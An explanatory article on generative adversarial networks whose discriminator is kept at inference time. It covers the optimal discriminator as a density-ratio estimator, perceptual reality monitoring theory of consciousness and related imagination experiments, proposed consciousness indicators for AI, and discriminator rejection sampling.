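# Generative Models That Keep a Real-versus-Generated Judge Active at Inference Time

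## What does a GAN's discriminator learn, and why is it usually thrown away?

A generative model is a program that learns from examples, such as photographs, and produces new examples of the same kind. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, is a generative model made of two neural networks. The generator turns random numbers into samples, such as images. The discriminator takes in a sample and estimates the probability that it came from the training data and not from the generator. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the design. Most people who train a GAN keep the generator and delete the discriminator once training ends.

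Some designs keep a discriminator, or another network with a comparable job, to score samples at inference time, when the trained model is in use and its weights no longer change. "Judge" here means any network, or any read-out of one, whose score affects samples while the system makes them. Perceptual reality monitoring theory, a theory of consciousness, holds that a perceptual state is conscious when an internal monitor marks it as a reliable reflection of the world now. A network that sorts real samples from generated ones looks at first sight like a candidate for that monitor. How far the resemblance goes depends on what a discriminator learns.

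### How the two networks train

The generator G maps a latent code z, a vector of random numbers from a simple fixed distribution such as a bell curve, to a sample G(z). Different codes give different images, so the generator defines a probability distribution over images, p_gen. This distribution is implicit, meaning that we can draw samples from it but usually can't calculate the probability of a given image (Chen, 2026, *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations*).

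The discriminator D is an ordinary two-class classifier. Half of its inputs come from the training data, with the label 1, and half come from the generator, with the label 0. Both networks train on the same quantity, in opposite directions:

V(D, G) = E_data[log D(x)] + E_z[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

E is an average over training images in the first term and over latent codes in the second. The first term is high when training images score near 1, and the second is high when generated images score near 0. Training adjusts the discriminator's weights to raise V and the generator's weights to lower it. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. In their experiments, the two networks took turns, one update each. Early in training, the discriminator scores generated images near 0, where log(1 − D) is nearly flat, so the generator gets almost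 no gradient. They therefore recommended training the generator to raise log D(G(z)) instead, which has the same end point and gives much stronger gradients at the start.

The generator receives no training images and learns about the data only from gradients passed through the discriminator, which is why *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (Goodfellow, 2017) suggests that the discriminator is more like a teacher than an adversary. The discriminator estimates a ratio of two probabilities.

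### The optimal discriminator

Hold the generator fixed and look for the discriminator that makes V as large as possible. V is a sum over images (an integral, if images vary continuously), and each image x contributes

p_data(x) log D(x) + p_gen(x) log(1 − D(x)).

An ideal discriminator can take any value at any image, so each contribution can be maximised separately. Write a for p_data(x), b for p_gen(x) and y for D(x). The derivative of a log y + b log(1 − y) is a/y − b/(1 − y), which is zero when y = a/(a + b). The optimal discriminator is therefore

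D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_gen(x)).

The logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds, log(D/(1 − D)). In a typical discriminator it is the raw output of the last layer, before a sigmoid function squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. Since 1 − D* equals p_gen/(p_data + p_gen), the two denominators cancel in the odds, and

logit of D*(x) = log( p_data(x) / p_gen(x) ).

The fraction on the right is the density ratio, or how much more probable a sample is under the data than under the generator. In *Discriminator Rejection Sampling*, Azadi, Olsson and colleagues (2018) derive the same result from the sigmoid, as p_data/p_gen = e^logit. If training goes perfectly, the network learns this ratio from labelled examples, without access to either probability.

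Suppose that only three images are possible, A, B and C.

| Image | Data probability | Generator probability | D* | Density ratio | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.667 | 2 | 0.693 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.545 | 1.2 | 0.182 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.286 | 0.4 | −0.916 |

This generator produces A half as often as it should and C 2.5 times as often as it should. Multiplying each generator probability by its ratio recovers the data probability (for A, 0.25 × 2 = 0.5), which is why a discriminator can be used to filter finished samples. But even the optimal discriminator is often wrong about single images. If it classifies A and B as real and C as generated, and half of its inputs come from each source, it is right 65 per cent of the time. No discriminator can do better, because the same image, such as C, can come from either the data or the generator.

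The table shows that D* depends on how often the generator produces an image, so it does not measure image quality. C makes up one fifth of the data, and it scores only 0.286 because the generator overproduces it. If the generator made C one time in ten, C would score 0.667 with no change in the image or the data. Liu, Kothari and Alahi (2019) point out in *Collaborative Sampling in Generative Adversarial Networks* that this becomes a practical problem in regions the generator almost never reaches. The ratio of data probability to generator probability rises sharply there, so a sample can score as highly realistic even though the data hardly ever contain anything like it.

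When the generator is perfect, p_gen equals p_data, so every ratio is 1, every logit is 0, and D* is 1/2 for every image. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that this is the game's only global optimum. At that point the discriminator can't help distinguish real images from generated ones, so there is no reason to keep it.

### Why the generator usually goes on alone

If training worked as in the proof, deleting the discriminator would lose nothing. Deleting it is also convenient, because sampling needs only a latent code and one pass through the generator. *Generative Predictive Distributions for Time Series* (2026), which applies GANs to forecasting, describes the discriminator as essential for estimation, with "no direct role once the generator has been estimated". The variational autoencoder, another kind of generative model, trains an encoder network alongside the network that produces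 samples, and Lu (2026) writes in *Generative Models* that the encoder is also discarded after training.

A GAN user who keeps a judge active at inference mainly risks losing speed. Two standard scores for image generators show how much a GAN can now achieve in a single pass. Both rely on Inception, a network that other researchers had already trained to classify photographs.

- The Inception Score is high when the classifier assigns each generated image confidently to one category and the images as a whole spread over many categories. Formally it is exp(E_x KL(p(y|x) ‖ p(y))), where y is the category and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another. Higher is better. The formula contains no real images, so a generator that made one sharp picture per category, again and again, would score very well.
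- The Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, does use real images. It takes Inception's internal features for a set of real and a set of generated images, fits a Gaussian distribution to each set, and measures the distance between the two Gaussians. Lower is better.

In 2018 the best published FID on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, was 18.65, according to Azadi and colleagues. *Cross-scale Aligned Supervision for Training GANs* (Hyun, Lee and Heo, 2026) reports 1.56 on ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels, from one pass through a generator of 960 million parameters. Its discriminator is a tenth of that size and is used only in training. Diffusion models, which build an image by removing noise in many small steps, can do better. The best in the paper's comparison reaches 1.13, but it needs about 500 network evaluations per image. The advantage GANs have left is that they need far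 fewer evaluations, and a judge that takes several passes per sample reduces it.

Discarding the discriminator still wastes some of the training effort. *Scalable GANs with Transformers* (2025) describes a model that took about 18 days to train, and most of that effort went into the discriminator.

### What a real discriminator still knows

Azadi and colleagues raise the obvious objection to keeping a discriminator, which is that training should already have moved any useful information from it into the generator. They offer three possible reasons why this might not happen. First, the proof assumes networks that can represent any function and training that adjusts probabilities directly, whereas real networks have finite capacity and training adjusts their weights. Second, producing a distribution may be harder for a network than detecting another network's errors in producing it, much as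 most people can see that a drawn hand looks wrong but can't draw a better one. Third, people stop training early to save money on computing.

These are conjectures, and the paper does not test them separately. There is firmer support for the claim that a trained discriminator retains useful information. Trained discriminators do not output 1/2 everywhere, and Azadi and colleagues cite earlier work that used them to give other generators skill ratings like those of chess players. Liu and colleagues likewise note that training hardly ever reaches the equilibrium in practice.

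The discriminator left after training can be poor, however. Like any classifier, it can overfit or underfit, and it can also forget what it learned earlier. *Self-Supervised GANs via Auxiliary Rotation Loss* (2018) tracked how well a discriminator's internal features could predict an image's category during training. Accuracy rose at first, then fell after 500,000 updates. The loss rewards only the separation of current real images from current generated ones, so training does nothing to preserve knowledge that no longer helps with that task.

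*Stop Throwing Away Discriminators! Re-using Adversaries for Test-Time Training* (Valvano, Leo and Tsaftaris, 2021) describes three conditions in which a discriminator can finish training. It may output 1/2 for the samples it usually receives but still detect clearly unrealistic ones. It may output 1/2 for everything, having forgotten what bad samples look like. Or it may have memorised the training examples and reject everything else. It is worth keeping only in the first condition. The paper's own system outlines parts of the heart in MRI scans, and its discriminator learns to tell human-drawn outlines from predicted ones. To prevent forgetting, the discriminator's training includes deliberately damaged outlines, labelled as fake, until the end. For each new scan, the system then adjusts a small add-on network until the predicted outline scores as realistic. On one dataset this raised the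 average overlap with the correct outline from 71.2 to 72.4 on a scale of 100, a modest gain given that the spread between cases was about 10 points. The method also does not quite fit the usual meaning of inference time, because some weights change.

A discriminator can rank images correctly and still give the wrong ratios. If the scores for A, B and C were 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the order would be the same as in the table, but the implied ratios would be 9, 1.5 and 0.11 instead of 2, 1.2 and 0.4. *Metropolis-Hastings Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) makes this point about calibration, which means that 70 per cent of the images scored 0.7 are real. Its remedy is to hold back some data, such as a tenth of the training set, and use it to fit a correction to the scores. Calibration alone is not enough, because, as Liu and colleagues observe, a useless classifier that guesses at random is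 perfectly calibrated on a balanced test set.

### Energy and Langevin dynamics

Methods that keep the discriminator often work with energies instead of ratios. An energy is a score E(x) that is low for probable inputs and high for improbable ones. *Your GAN is Secretly an Energy-based Model* (Che, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard definition, p(x) = e^(−E(x))/Z, where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Adding 10 to every energy leaves the probabilities unchanged, because Z changes to compensate. This is useful because Z usually takes far too much computation to calculate. Subtracting the discriminator's logit from the generator's energy gives the energy of the data. For image A, taking minus the logarithm of each probability as its energy, this is 1.386 − 0.693 = 0.693.

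Langevin dynamics is a way to draw samples when only the energy is available. It starts from some x and repeats the update

x_new = x − (ε/2)∇E(x) + √ε n,

where ε is a small step size, ∇E(x) is the slope of the energy at x, and n is fresh Gaussian noise. The slope term moves x towards more probable inputs. Without the noise every run would slide into the nearest dip and stay there. With it, the run spends time in each region in proportion to the region's probability, though exactly so only in the limit of tiny steps and endless repetition.

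### What "real" means to a discriminator

Here, "real" means "drawn from the training data", not "caused by the outside world now". A training photograph scores as real even if nothing in front of a camera looks like it today, and a live picture of something the training data never contained may score as fake. Valvano and colleagues encountered a version of this problem. Their discriminator received only the outline of the heart, so it did not penalise a plausible outline that failed to match the patient's scan.

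A realism score measures how much an input resembles the training data, while a source judgement is a verdict on whether a state arose outside the system or within it. GAN training does not clearly separate the two, because the samples labelled "fake" come from the system's own generator. At inference time, every sample comes from the generator, so a source judgement would always be the same, but the realism score still varies from image to image.

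A discriminator can be trained directly to identify the source of its input. *Learning beyond sensations* (Deperrois, Petrovici and colleagues, 2023) compares an ordinary GAN with a model of the sleeping and waking brain. In that model, pathways running up from early sensory cortex act as the discriminator and learn to distinguish activity evoked by a stimulus from activity the brain generates in a dream. The model uses the standard GAN loss, with waking activity in place of training images and dream activity in place of generated ones.

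## What does perceptual reality monitoring theory ask of a monitor?

The brain produces sensory activity without an external cause both in dreams and while awake. Perceptual reality monitoring theory (PRM) explains consciousness by the mechanism that distinguishes such activity from perception of the world. The neuroscientist Hakwan Lau proposed the theory in 2019 and developed it in a 2022 book, *In Consciousness We Trust*. It is one of the higher-order theories, which hold that a mental state is conscious only if the subject is in some way aware of being in it. For example, a visual representation of a red dot is a first-order state because it is about the world, while a representation of oneself as seeing a red dot is a higher-order state because it is about one's own mental state.

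### Why a brain would need a monitor

Michel, in *The perceptual reality monitoring theory*, begins by noting that sensory neurons can fire for many reasons. Neurons that normally respond to faces can fire spontaneously, and just as fast as when a face is in view. If someone memorises five objects and then waits ten seconds with nothing to look at, researchers can still decode the objects from activity in visual areas. An expectation can activate the representation of a stimulus before the stimulus arrives. In each case the neurons represent something that is not there, and the person would be wrong to believe it was. Michel concludes that similar signals must sometimes have different effects on belief, so the brain needs a gateway between perception and thought.

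Imagination makes the problem worse, and *Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?* (Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea, 2026) explains why the brain does not simply keep it separate from perception. Someone who wonders whether a couch will fit through the front door can picture it turning, but this helps only if the mental image draws on what perception has already learned about how objects look as they move. A complete duplicate of the perceptual system would supply that knowledge, but it would be very wasteful. A copy of the current representation alone would lack that knowledge, just as a photograph of a video game's screen can't be played. Reusing the perceptual system is the efficient solution, and brain imaging and single-cell recordings both indicate that the brain does this. But then similar activity might mean that someone is seeing a couch or only imagining one.

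### From signal to belief

Michel calls the mechanism at the gateway a "discriminator", after the network in a GAN, and treats the sensory systems as its generators. "Monitor" here always means the mechanism that PRM posits, not the GAN network.

Some signals never reach the monitor because they are too weak or too brief, or because they come from a place with no direct connection to it, such as the cells that carry signals out of the retina. Those that do arrive may have an external cause, or they may be noise or top-down activity, such as imagery and expectation. Nothing in a signal identifies its cause directly, so the monitor has to infer the cause from cues.

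Michel thinks the most important cue is probably the signal-to-noise ratio, or how far the current activity stands out from the usual noise. Suppose a group of neurons fires 10 times a second on average when there is no stimulus, with a standard deviation of 2. A rate of 16 is three standard deviations above that average and probably has an external cause, while a rate of 11 could easily be chance. If the noise averaged 15, a rate of 16 could easily be chance too. The monitor therefore needs an estimate of the noise, and Michel thinks it more plausible that this is an assumed value than one the monitor keeps measuring.

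Voluntary control is another cue, because a signal that changes with a person's intentions is more likely to be self-generated. It isn't enough alone, since people also change what they see by moving their eyes. Predictability may help too, because involuntary internal signals are usually less predictable than external ones. Dijkstra and colleagues find similar limits in every cue they consider. Imagination is usually less detailed than perception, but someone who pictures the couch may also picture its colour. Images can come to mind involuntarily, and attention exerts top-down control over real perception. The researchers infer that the brain weighs several cues together and adjusts the weights to the task.

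On Michel's hypothesis, the monitor's output contains something like a pointer. In computing, a pointer is a symbol that gives the memory address of some information without copying it. If the representation of a red dot is at address 101, the monitor's output gives that address and classifies the state stored there, either as a reliable guide to the present world or as the system's own product. This output is a higher-order representation because it refers to one of the system's own states and classifies it. It doesn't have to repeat that the dot is red. The system that forms beliefs can follow the pointer, retrieve the content and arrive at the belief that one is seeing a red dot.

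Michel calls the result a stubborn disposition to believe. A person who knows there is no red dot still feels drawn to believe there is one as long as the monitor classifies the signal as reliable. Lau uses the term "assertoric force" for the way experience presents itself as true. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two equal lines still look unequal to people who have measured them.

Michel also considers a fault in which the neurons for a red dot fire normally but fail to activate the monitor. The brain then represents the dot, but the person is unaware of seeing it and has no inclination to believe it is there. According to PRM, this is unconscious perception, and a feature becomes conscious when the monitor sends the belief system a pointer to the state that represents it. The theory also allows for conscious imagining, because the monitor can send a pointer to a state it classifies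 as internally generated, without the person feeling an urge to believe what they imagine.

Michel applies the account to a simple robot with colour sensors, a monitor and a general system for forming beliefs. Noise sometimes activates the red sensor. If the monitor classifies the signal as reliable, the robot is disposed to believe that something red is present, even when it has been told otherwise, and it could report the conflict. If its red and blue sensors also gave nearly the same signal, so that the monitor pointed to the same address for both, red and blue surfaces would be alike from the robot's perspective, whatever it was told about them. Michel uses this second case to combine PRM with quality space theory, which identifies how a colour looks with the set of colours the subject can distinguish it from. He calls such a robot "as good as any other guess" about what a conscious artificial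 system would look like.

### How close is the monitor to a GAN's discriminator?

Gershman (2019), in *The Generative Adversarial Brain*, proposed that the brain learns roughly as a GAN does. In one of his examples, people in a wallpapered bathroom seem to see the pattern in full detail even at the edge of their vision, where the eye supplies very little. They may be just as certain that the pattern continues behind their heads, but they don't experience seeing it there. So the strength of a belief can't explain why some contents feel real. Gershman suggests that we experience whatever content a discriminator endorses as real. The visual system's simulations of the periphery are good enough for the discriminator to accept, but its simulations of what lies behind the head are not.

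His discriminator differs from the one in an ordinary GAN, because it receives pairs. Each pair contains a sensory input x and a hypothesis z about its cause. One pathway takes real input and infers a cause, which gives pairs with the distribution q(x, z) = P(x)G(z|x). Another starts from a cause and simulates the input it would produce, which gives p(x, z) = P(z)G(x|z). The derivation for an ordinary GAN carries over, so the optimal discriminator is

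D*(x, z) = q(x, z) / (q(x, z) + p(x, z)).

As in an ordinary GAN, the optimal discriminator's output is 1/2 everywhere once the two distributions match. That match is good for learning, but the discriminator could then no longer tell imagination from perception.

Gershman's account relies on adversarial training, which rewards a generator for fooling the discriminator, whereas Michel's monitor exists to prevent internal signals from having the effects of external ones. Gershman can explain vivid illusions as successes of the generator, but he has to explain why ordinary imagination doesn't fool the discriminator too. Michel's account needs a mechanism that separates internal from external signals during perception, but the brain need not have acquired it through adversarial training. Gershman describes his discussion of psychology and neuroscience as "rampantly speculative".

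Lau also takes the comparison seriously. His Big Think essay for general readers, *The consciousness battle*, discusses John Locke's idea that people have an inner sense that observes the mind. Locke's critics asked why a system that already detects the world would need another organ. Lau answers that the brain uses the same neurons for seeing a cat and imagining one, so something has to work out which is happening. He adds that this inner critic may also push the rest of the system to make better predictions, as a discriminator does in training.

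The essay considers a robot with a very complex architecture of this kind. Lau expects that it could use its perceptual machinery to imagine, and perhaps to "dream", and that it could not reason away its pain. He does not conclude that it would be conscious, because nobody could be certain of that, though he says the same of animals. His book *In Consciousness We Trust* is more definite. According to Phillips and Brown's (2022) review, Lau thinks that most simple robots are not conscious but that engineers could build relatively simple ones that were. Lau and Michel have nevertheless denied that current AI systems meet the theory's conditions. In 2021 they wrote that a monitor must send its output to a system for general belief formation and rational decision-making, and a network that only sorts images lacks such a system.

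### What experiments with people have found

If imagination and perception share neurons, people should sometimes confuse them. In 1910 the psychologist Mary Cheves West Perky asked people to imagine objects on a wall while a hidden projector showed faint pictures of the same objects. All of them mistook the pictures for their own imagery. The usual explanation is that the brain discounts signals that match what a person intends to imagine. The experiment is hard to repeat because participants who learn that a real picture might appear start looking for one.

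Dijkstra and Fleming (2023), in *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination*, avoided this by testing each participant only once. Online participants watched flickering visual noise and imagined stripes tilted left or right. After each of ten trials, they rated the vividness of their imagery from 1 to 5. On the tenth, without warning, real stripes gradually appeared until they were just about visible. These stripes were either tilted the same way as the imagined ones or perpendicular to them. The participants then said whether real stripes had been on the screen.

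The experiment compared three models. In the formulas below, X is the signal from the screen, V is the signal from imagery, and α is a weight. P is the total used to judge reality, and I is the vividness of the image. A participant answers "real" when P is above a threshold, which the simulations set at 2.5.

| Model | Reality signal | Vividness | Effect of matching stripes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate sources | P = X | I = V | None |
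| Imagery explains the input away | P = αX − V | I = V | Fewer "real" answers |
| Mixed sources | P = V + αX | I = V + αX | More "real" answers and more vivid imagery |

Suppose that X is 1, V is 2 and α is 1. The mixed model gives a total of 3, which crosses the threshold, although neither signal would alone. Subtraction gives −1 and separate sources give 1, so under either of those models the participant should answer "imagined". The models have a separate signal for each tilt, so imagery and input combine in this way only when their tilts match.

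The results fitted the mixed model. In the group whose imagery matched the stripes, 41 per cent judged the stripes real, against 25 per cent in the other group. The matching group had 146 people and the other had 126, after the researchers excluded 128 of the original 400, mostly for being poor at telling the two tilts apart. Within the matching group, participants who answered "real" rated the vividness of their imagery at 3.12 on average, and those who answered "imagined" rated it at 2.16.

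Participants might have mistakenly rated the vividness of the real stripes instead of their imagery, so Dijkstra and Fleming ran a second experiment in which no stripes ever appeared. They recruited until 40 usable participants had reported seeing stripes anyway. Across all 339 people, average vividness on the last trial was 2.80 for those who thought they had seen real stripes and 2.29 for the rest. A strong enough mental image can therefore be mistaken for reality even when no real stripes are shown. Similarly, the earlier paper *Mistaking imagination for reality* analysed 96 people and found that they were more likely to report a pattern while imagining that same pattern.

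These findings count against voluntary control as the main cue, at least for faint images. Everyone in the study was imagining on purpose, yet this did not lead them to discount matching stripes. Dijkstra and Fleming suggest that the brain may discount self-produced signals mainly when they are strong, such as the shift of the whole visual scene when the eyes move. People's confidence does not seem to be a better cue either. *Confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality* describes an experiment in which people looked for stripes while imagining the same stripes, perpendicular ones or nothing. Their confidence ratings did not distinguish imagined stripes from real ones.

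Dijkstra, von Rein and colleagues then looked for the mechanism in the brain in a study published in *Neuron* in 2025. Scientific American's *How the Brain Tells Imagination from Reality* describes how participants in a scanner imagined left- or right-tilted stripes and reported whether stripes were really on the screen, as they were half the time. Activity in the fusiform gyrus, a visual region near the temples, predicted whether people took a pattern to be real, even when they had only imagined it. The researchers call this activity a "reality signal" and think it adds imagery and perception together. Another region, the anterior insula, seems to compare the signal with a threshold to produce a yes-or-no judgment.

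Nakamura and Lau (2025), in *Perceptual metacognition beyond confidence*, describe the result much as PRM would, as signals in the fusiform gyrus that higher brain regions monitor. This reading is reasonable, but the scans show only a correlation. Dijkstra told *Scientific American* that the next step is to stimulate the fusiform gyrus and see whether things seem more or less real, which is technically very difficult.

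PRM also predicts that if the monitor relies on an assumed noise level, it will make errors whenever that assumption is out of date. Michel cites experiments in which people were more likely to report absent stimuli when their visual neurons happened to be more excitable just beforehand. They also rated visibility and confidence higher, even when they were no more accurate. In another experiment, researchers injected noise into the visual cortex, and accuracy fell while confidence rose.

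Blindsight may be the opposite error. Some people with damage to the primary visual cortex can respond correctly to things they say they don't see. Suppose the monitor in the earlier example accepts any rate above 14, and an injury reduces the average noise from 10 to 4 and its standard deviation to 1. If a stimulus now produces a rate of 8, that is four standard deviations above the new average, which is enough to guide a response, but a monitor that still uses the threshold of 14 will reject it.

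Real stimuli that behave like internal ones should also be able to trick the monitor. If a tiny projector on a contact lens keeps an image fixed on the retina, the image moves with the eye, which external objects normally do not do, and in most cases it fades from view. PRM can explain both excessive and missing experiences by shifting the monitor's threshold, so these cases vary in value as evidence. The strongest evidence comes from cases where researchers measured the excitability or added the noise themselves, because they can't then choose the monitor's error after seeing the result.

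### Objections to the theory

The findings on signal strength support monitoring in general more than they support PRM. *How does your brain know what's real?* (Ekhlasi, Olsson and colleagues, 2026) describes how the competing theories differ. In PRM, a dedicated signal indicates whether a state reflects reality. In higher-order state space theory, the main cue is the vividness of the representation. In a third group of theories, higher-order states have rich content of their own. The mixed model requires only vividness and a threshold, so it fits higher-order state space theory at least as well as PRM.

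However, vividness alone probably doesn't explain how people tell perception from imagination. *Imagery* points out that people can vividly imagine impossible objects and can often move an image around at will. Dijkstra similarly notes that nobody takes a pink elephant for real, however clearly they picture it. Ekhlasi and colleagues searched two public sets of brain scans for regions that distinguish perception from imagination regardless of content. They found candidates in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, the dorsal parietal cortex and the left ventral occipital cortex, but have not yet tested whether any of these carries a signal independent of vividness.

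*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) presents another objection, a dilemma for higher-order theories in general. If a perception is conscious only because of a higher-order state, that state either needs a further one to make it conscious, and so on without end, or it is unconscious. The second option leaves the theory to explain how an unconscious state can make another state conscious. A defender of PRM can accept that option. The monitor works automatically, and nothing in Michel's account requires anyone to be conscious of its output. On this view, a perception's being conscious consists in its standing in this relation to the monitor and the belief system, so the monitor needs no consciousness of its own to pass on.

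That reply stops the regress but doesn't explain why the arrangement should feel like anything. Phillips and Brown remark that it is easy to conceive of a "zombie", a system with a monitor and no experience, and that Lau does not claim to have solved this problem. For Michel, PRM explains why some states are conscious and others aren't, while a theory such as quality space theory has to explain why conscious states feel as they do. Critics who think that biology matters will not accept even PRM's part of the explanation, since PRM assumes that information processing is enough for consciousness. Without that assumption, the theory would imply nothing about computer programs.

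Phillips and Brown also complain that the theory is underspecified. Lau says little in his book about how the monitor computes its verdict, beyond the general analogy with GANs. It is unclear whether the monitor classifies single neurons, groups of neurons or whole stages of processing, and whether one mechanism or several sort noise, perception, memory and imagination. Michel's cues and pointers are more definite, but he presents them as hypotheses. Thoughts and emotions are another gap, as Lau concedes. It is hard to say, for example, what monitoring the reality of a thought about calculus would involve.

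Animals pose another problem for the theory. Lau places the human monitor in the prefrontal cortex and doubts that many other species are conscious. But animals without a prefrontal cortex presumably have just as much sensory noise, and they still act effectively. Phillips and Brown ask what filters the noise for them, and why that filter wouldn't produce consciousness too. The best reply for a defender of PRM is that the filter must also classify the system's states for a general belief system. The link to belief is then essential to the theory, and a simple sensory filter isn't enough for consciousness in an animal or a machine.

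Finally, much of the evidence rests on what people say they see. Phillips has argued that people with blindsight may have weak conscious vision and be cautious about reporting it. Lau points to a betting task in which one patient was worse at judging his own accuracy in his blind field, but Phillips and Brown answer that caution and weak awareness could also explain this. In 2006, Lau and Passingham found that people could identify a shape equally well under two kinds of masking, yet said they had seen it more often under one than the other. That supports a separation between perceiving a shape and being aware of it, but only if the reports are accurate.

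### Five tests for a monitor

Researchers have turned theories like PRM into indicators for assessing AI systems, which are features that make consciousness more likely if the theory is right. *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025) describes the indicators as a way "to inform credences about whether particular AI systems are conscious", so finding one in a system doesn't prove that the system is conscious. Four of the indicators come from computational higher-order theories.

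- HOT-1: the system's perception modules are generative, work from the top down or are subject to noise, so that their activity can have more than one source.
- HOT-2: a metacognitive monitor, meaning one directed at the system's own states, distinguishes reliable perceptual representations from noise.
- HOT-3: the system is an agent with a general process for forming beliefs and choosing actions, and it is strongly disposed to believe what the monitor endorses.
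- HOT-4: the system represents qualities with sparse and smooth codes, in which few units are active and similar things have similar codes, so that the codes form a quality space.

Lau suggests in his book that a GAN may have the first two. The five tests below divide the requirements more finely so that this can be checked for a particular design. They are reconstructed from the texts of Lau, Michel and Gershman and from the indicators, none of which gives this list.

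1. The monitor runs during ordinary operation. PRM explains why a particular state is conscious at a particular time, so the monitor has to be working at that time. A mechanism that helped the system to learn and then stopped would leave every later state unmonitored. This test is more implicit in the texts than the others, since Gershman's discriminator serves both learning and perception.

2. The monitor reads the system's own first-order states. Michel's pointer gives an address inside the system. An expert who examines somebody else's photograph for signs of forgery is perceiving an object in the world, and however good the verdict is, it is not a higher-order representation.

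3. The monitor receives states of both outside and inside origin. This follows from Michel's account of the inputs and from HOT-1. With only one source, there would be nothing to monitor.

4. The monitor judges whether a state reflects the world now. An imagined kitchen can look exactly like a real one, so a high realism score is not enough. A vivid memory of yesterday's rain fails as well, although the rain was real. The monitor may use strength or any other cue to reach its verdict, as people seem to do, but the verdict has to concern the present world.

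5. The verdict informs a general system of belief and action that is strongly disposed to follow it. "General" means that the system can use the resulting belief in reasoning about anything else and in deciding what to do. A verdict that only triggers one fixed response, such as deleting a file, does not meet this condition. The disposition must also be stubborn, in that it persists when the system has other evidence that the verdict is wrong.

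HOT-4 has no separate test because one would barely distinguish between designs. All deep neural networks have smooth representations, and engineers have familiar ways to make these representations sparse. HOT-4 still matters because, according to PRM, there is no consciousness without qualities. A system could therefore pass all five tests and still lack something the theory requires.

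## How does rejection sampling use the discriminator to filter finished samples?

Rejection sampling is a classical way to turn samples from one distribution into samples from another. It requires a distribution that is easy to sample from and the ratio of the two distributions' probabilities at each point. A trained GAN provides both, because the generator produces samples and the discriminator's logit estimates the logarithm of the density ratio. In discriminator rejection sampling (DRS), Azadi and colleagues combine the two after training, without changing the generator.

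### From logit to acceptance

The idealised procedure has five steps.

1. Find M, the largest density ratio that any sample can have.
2. Draw a latent code and run the generator to get a finished image x.
3. Run the discriminator on x and read its logit. The density ratio is e^logit.
4. Divide the ratio by M to get the acceptance probability, which is the same as e^(logit − log M).
5. Draw a random number between 0 and 1. If it is below the acceptance probability, keep the image. If not, discard the image and go back to step 2.

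In the example with images A, B and C, the largest ratio is 2, so M is 2. On average, the filter would treat 1,000 generated samples as follows.

| Image | Density ratio | Acceptance probability | Generated | Kept | Share of kept samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 250 | 250 | 50% |
| B | 1.2 | 0.6 | 250 | 150 | 30% |
| C | 0.4 | 0.2 | 500 | 100 | 20% |

The last column matches the data distribution exactly, even though the generator still makes C far too often, but the filter discards half of the samples. With exact ratios, the filter always keeps 1/M of the samples, so a single kind of image that the generator makes too rarely can make the method very inefficient. If the generator makes one kind of image a thousand times too rarely, M is at least 1,000 and the filter discards at least 999 of every 1,000 samples, however good the other images are.

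Discarding every image whose ratio falls below a cut-off doesn't restore the distribution, though it would be simpler. A cut-off between 0.4 and 1.2 removes all copies of C and leaves equal numbers of A and B. A higher one leaves only A, and a lower one removes nothing. Because C makes up a fifth of the data, the filter has to keep some copies of it and drop others, which only a random decision can do.

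Azadi and colleagues checked this on a toy dataset of points in a plane, grouped into a five-by-five grid of small Gaussian clusters. A hard cut-off set to keep the same share of samples as DRS lost 5 of the 25 clusters completely. When they also skipped the extra training that brings the discriminator closer to its optimum, the surviving points came from only 4 clusters, although those points were the best of any version.

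### What fails in practice

The exact result needs an optimal discriminator, which nobody has, and it isn't clear that one would be desirable. A discriminator perfectly trained on a finite set of photographs would accept only those photographs. On large datasets, the generator's images and the real ones also barely overlap, so the true ratio would be zero for almost everything the generator makes. Azadi and colleagues suspect that an imperfect discriminator can still separate better images from worse ones when the true probability of both is zero, but they admit that their best argument for the approximation is that it seems to work.

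M is also hard to compute, because finding the maximum exactly would mean checking every possible image. DRS estimates M from 10,000 generated samples and raises the estimate whenever a later sample scores higher. Samples filtered before an increase had slightly too high a chance of acceptance, but the increases were rare and small.

The most serious problem is that rejection sampling can reject almost every sample. Images have many dimensions, and in high dimensions the largest ratio tends to be far larger than a typical one. When Azadi and colleagues computed acceptance probabilities for 20,000 generated samples, 98.9 per cent were below 0.0001. To fix this, they convert the acceptance probability a to a logit, F = log(a/(1 − a)), subtract an offset γ, and convert the result back to a probability. A negative γ raises every sample's odds of acceptance by the same factor. For ImageNet they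 set γ in each batch to the 80th percentile of F, which gives an image at that percentile a 50 per cent chance of acceptance.

The offset γ lets the filter accept more samples, but the accepted samples no longer match the data distribution exactly. Suppose γ doubles the odds of acceptance in the three-image example. A is still always accepted, B's acceptance probability rises from 0.6 to 0.75, and C's rises from 0.2 to 0.33. The filter now keeps about 604 samples in 1,000 instead of 500, but the mixture is 41 per cent A, 31 per cent B and 28 per cent C. That is much closer to the data than the raw generator's 25, 25 and 50, though C is still too common.

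### How much it helped

In the test with 25 clusters, Azadi and colleagues counted a point as good if it lay within four standard deviations of the centre of its nearest cluster. Averaged over five trained models, DRS raised the share of good points from 70 to 90 per cent. The average number of clusters with at least one good point was 24.8 both with and without DRS, so the gain did not come from rejecting all the points in difficult clusters.

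For ImageNet they used the Self-Attention GAN, the leading model of 2018. Its training used a hinge loss, which rewards the discriminator for getting images on the right side of a margin and so does not produce a probability. They therefore added one layer on top of the discriminator and trained it on 10,000 real and 10,000 generated images with the ordinary two-class loss. With their improved version of the model, DRS raised the Inception Score from 62.36 to 76.08 and lowered the FID from 14.79 to 13.57. (The paper's abstract prints 13.75.)

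DRS raised the Inception Score by 22 per cent but cut the FID by only 8 per cent. The images it rejected were on average harder for a classifier to recognise, so the filter was well suited to raising the Inception Score. FID is the stricter test here because it compares the samples with real images. Further training at a very low learning rate had already cut the FID from 18.21 to 14.79, nearly three times as much as the filter did.

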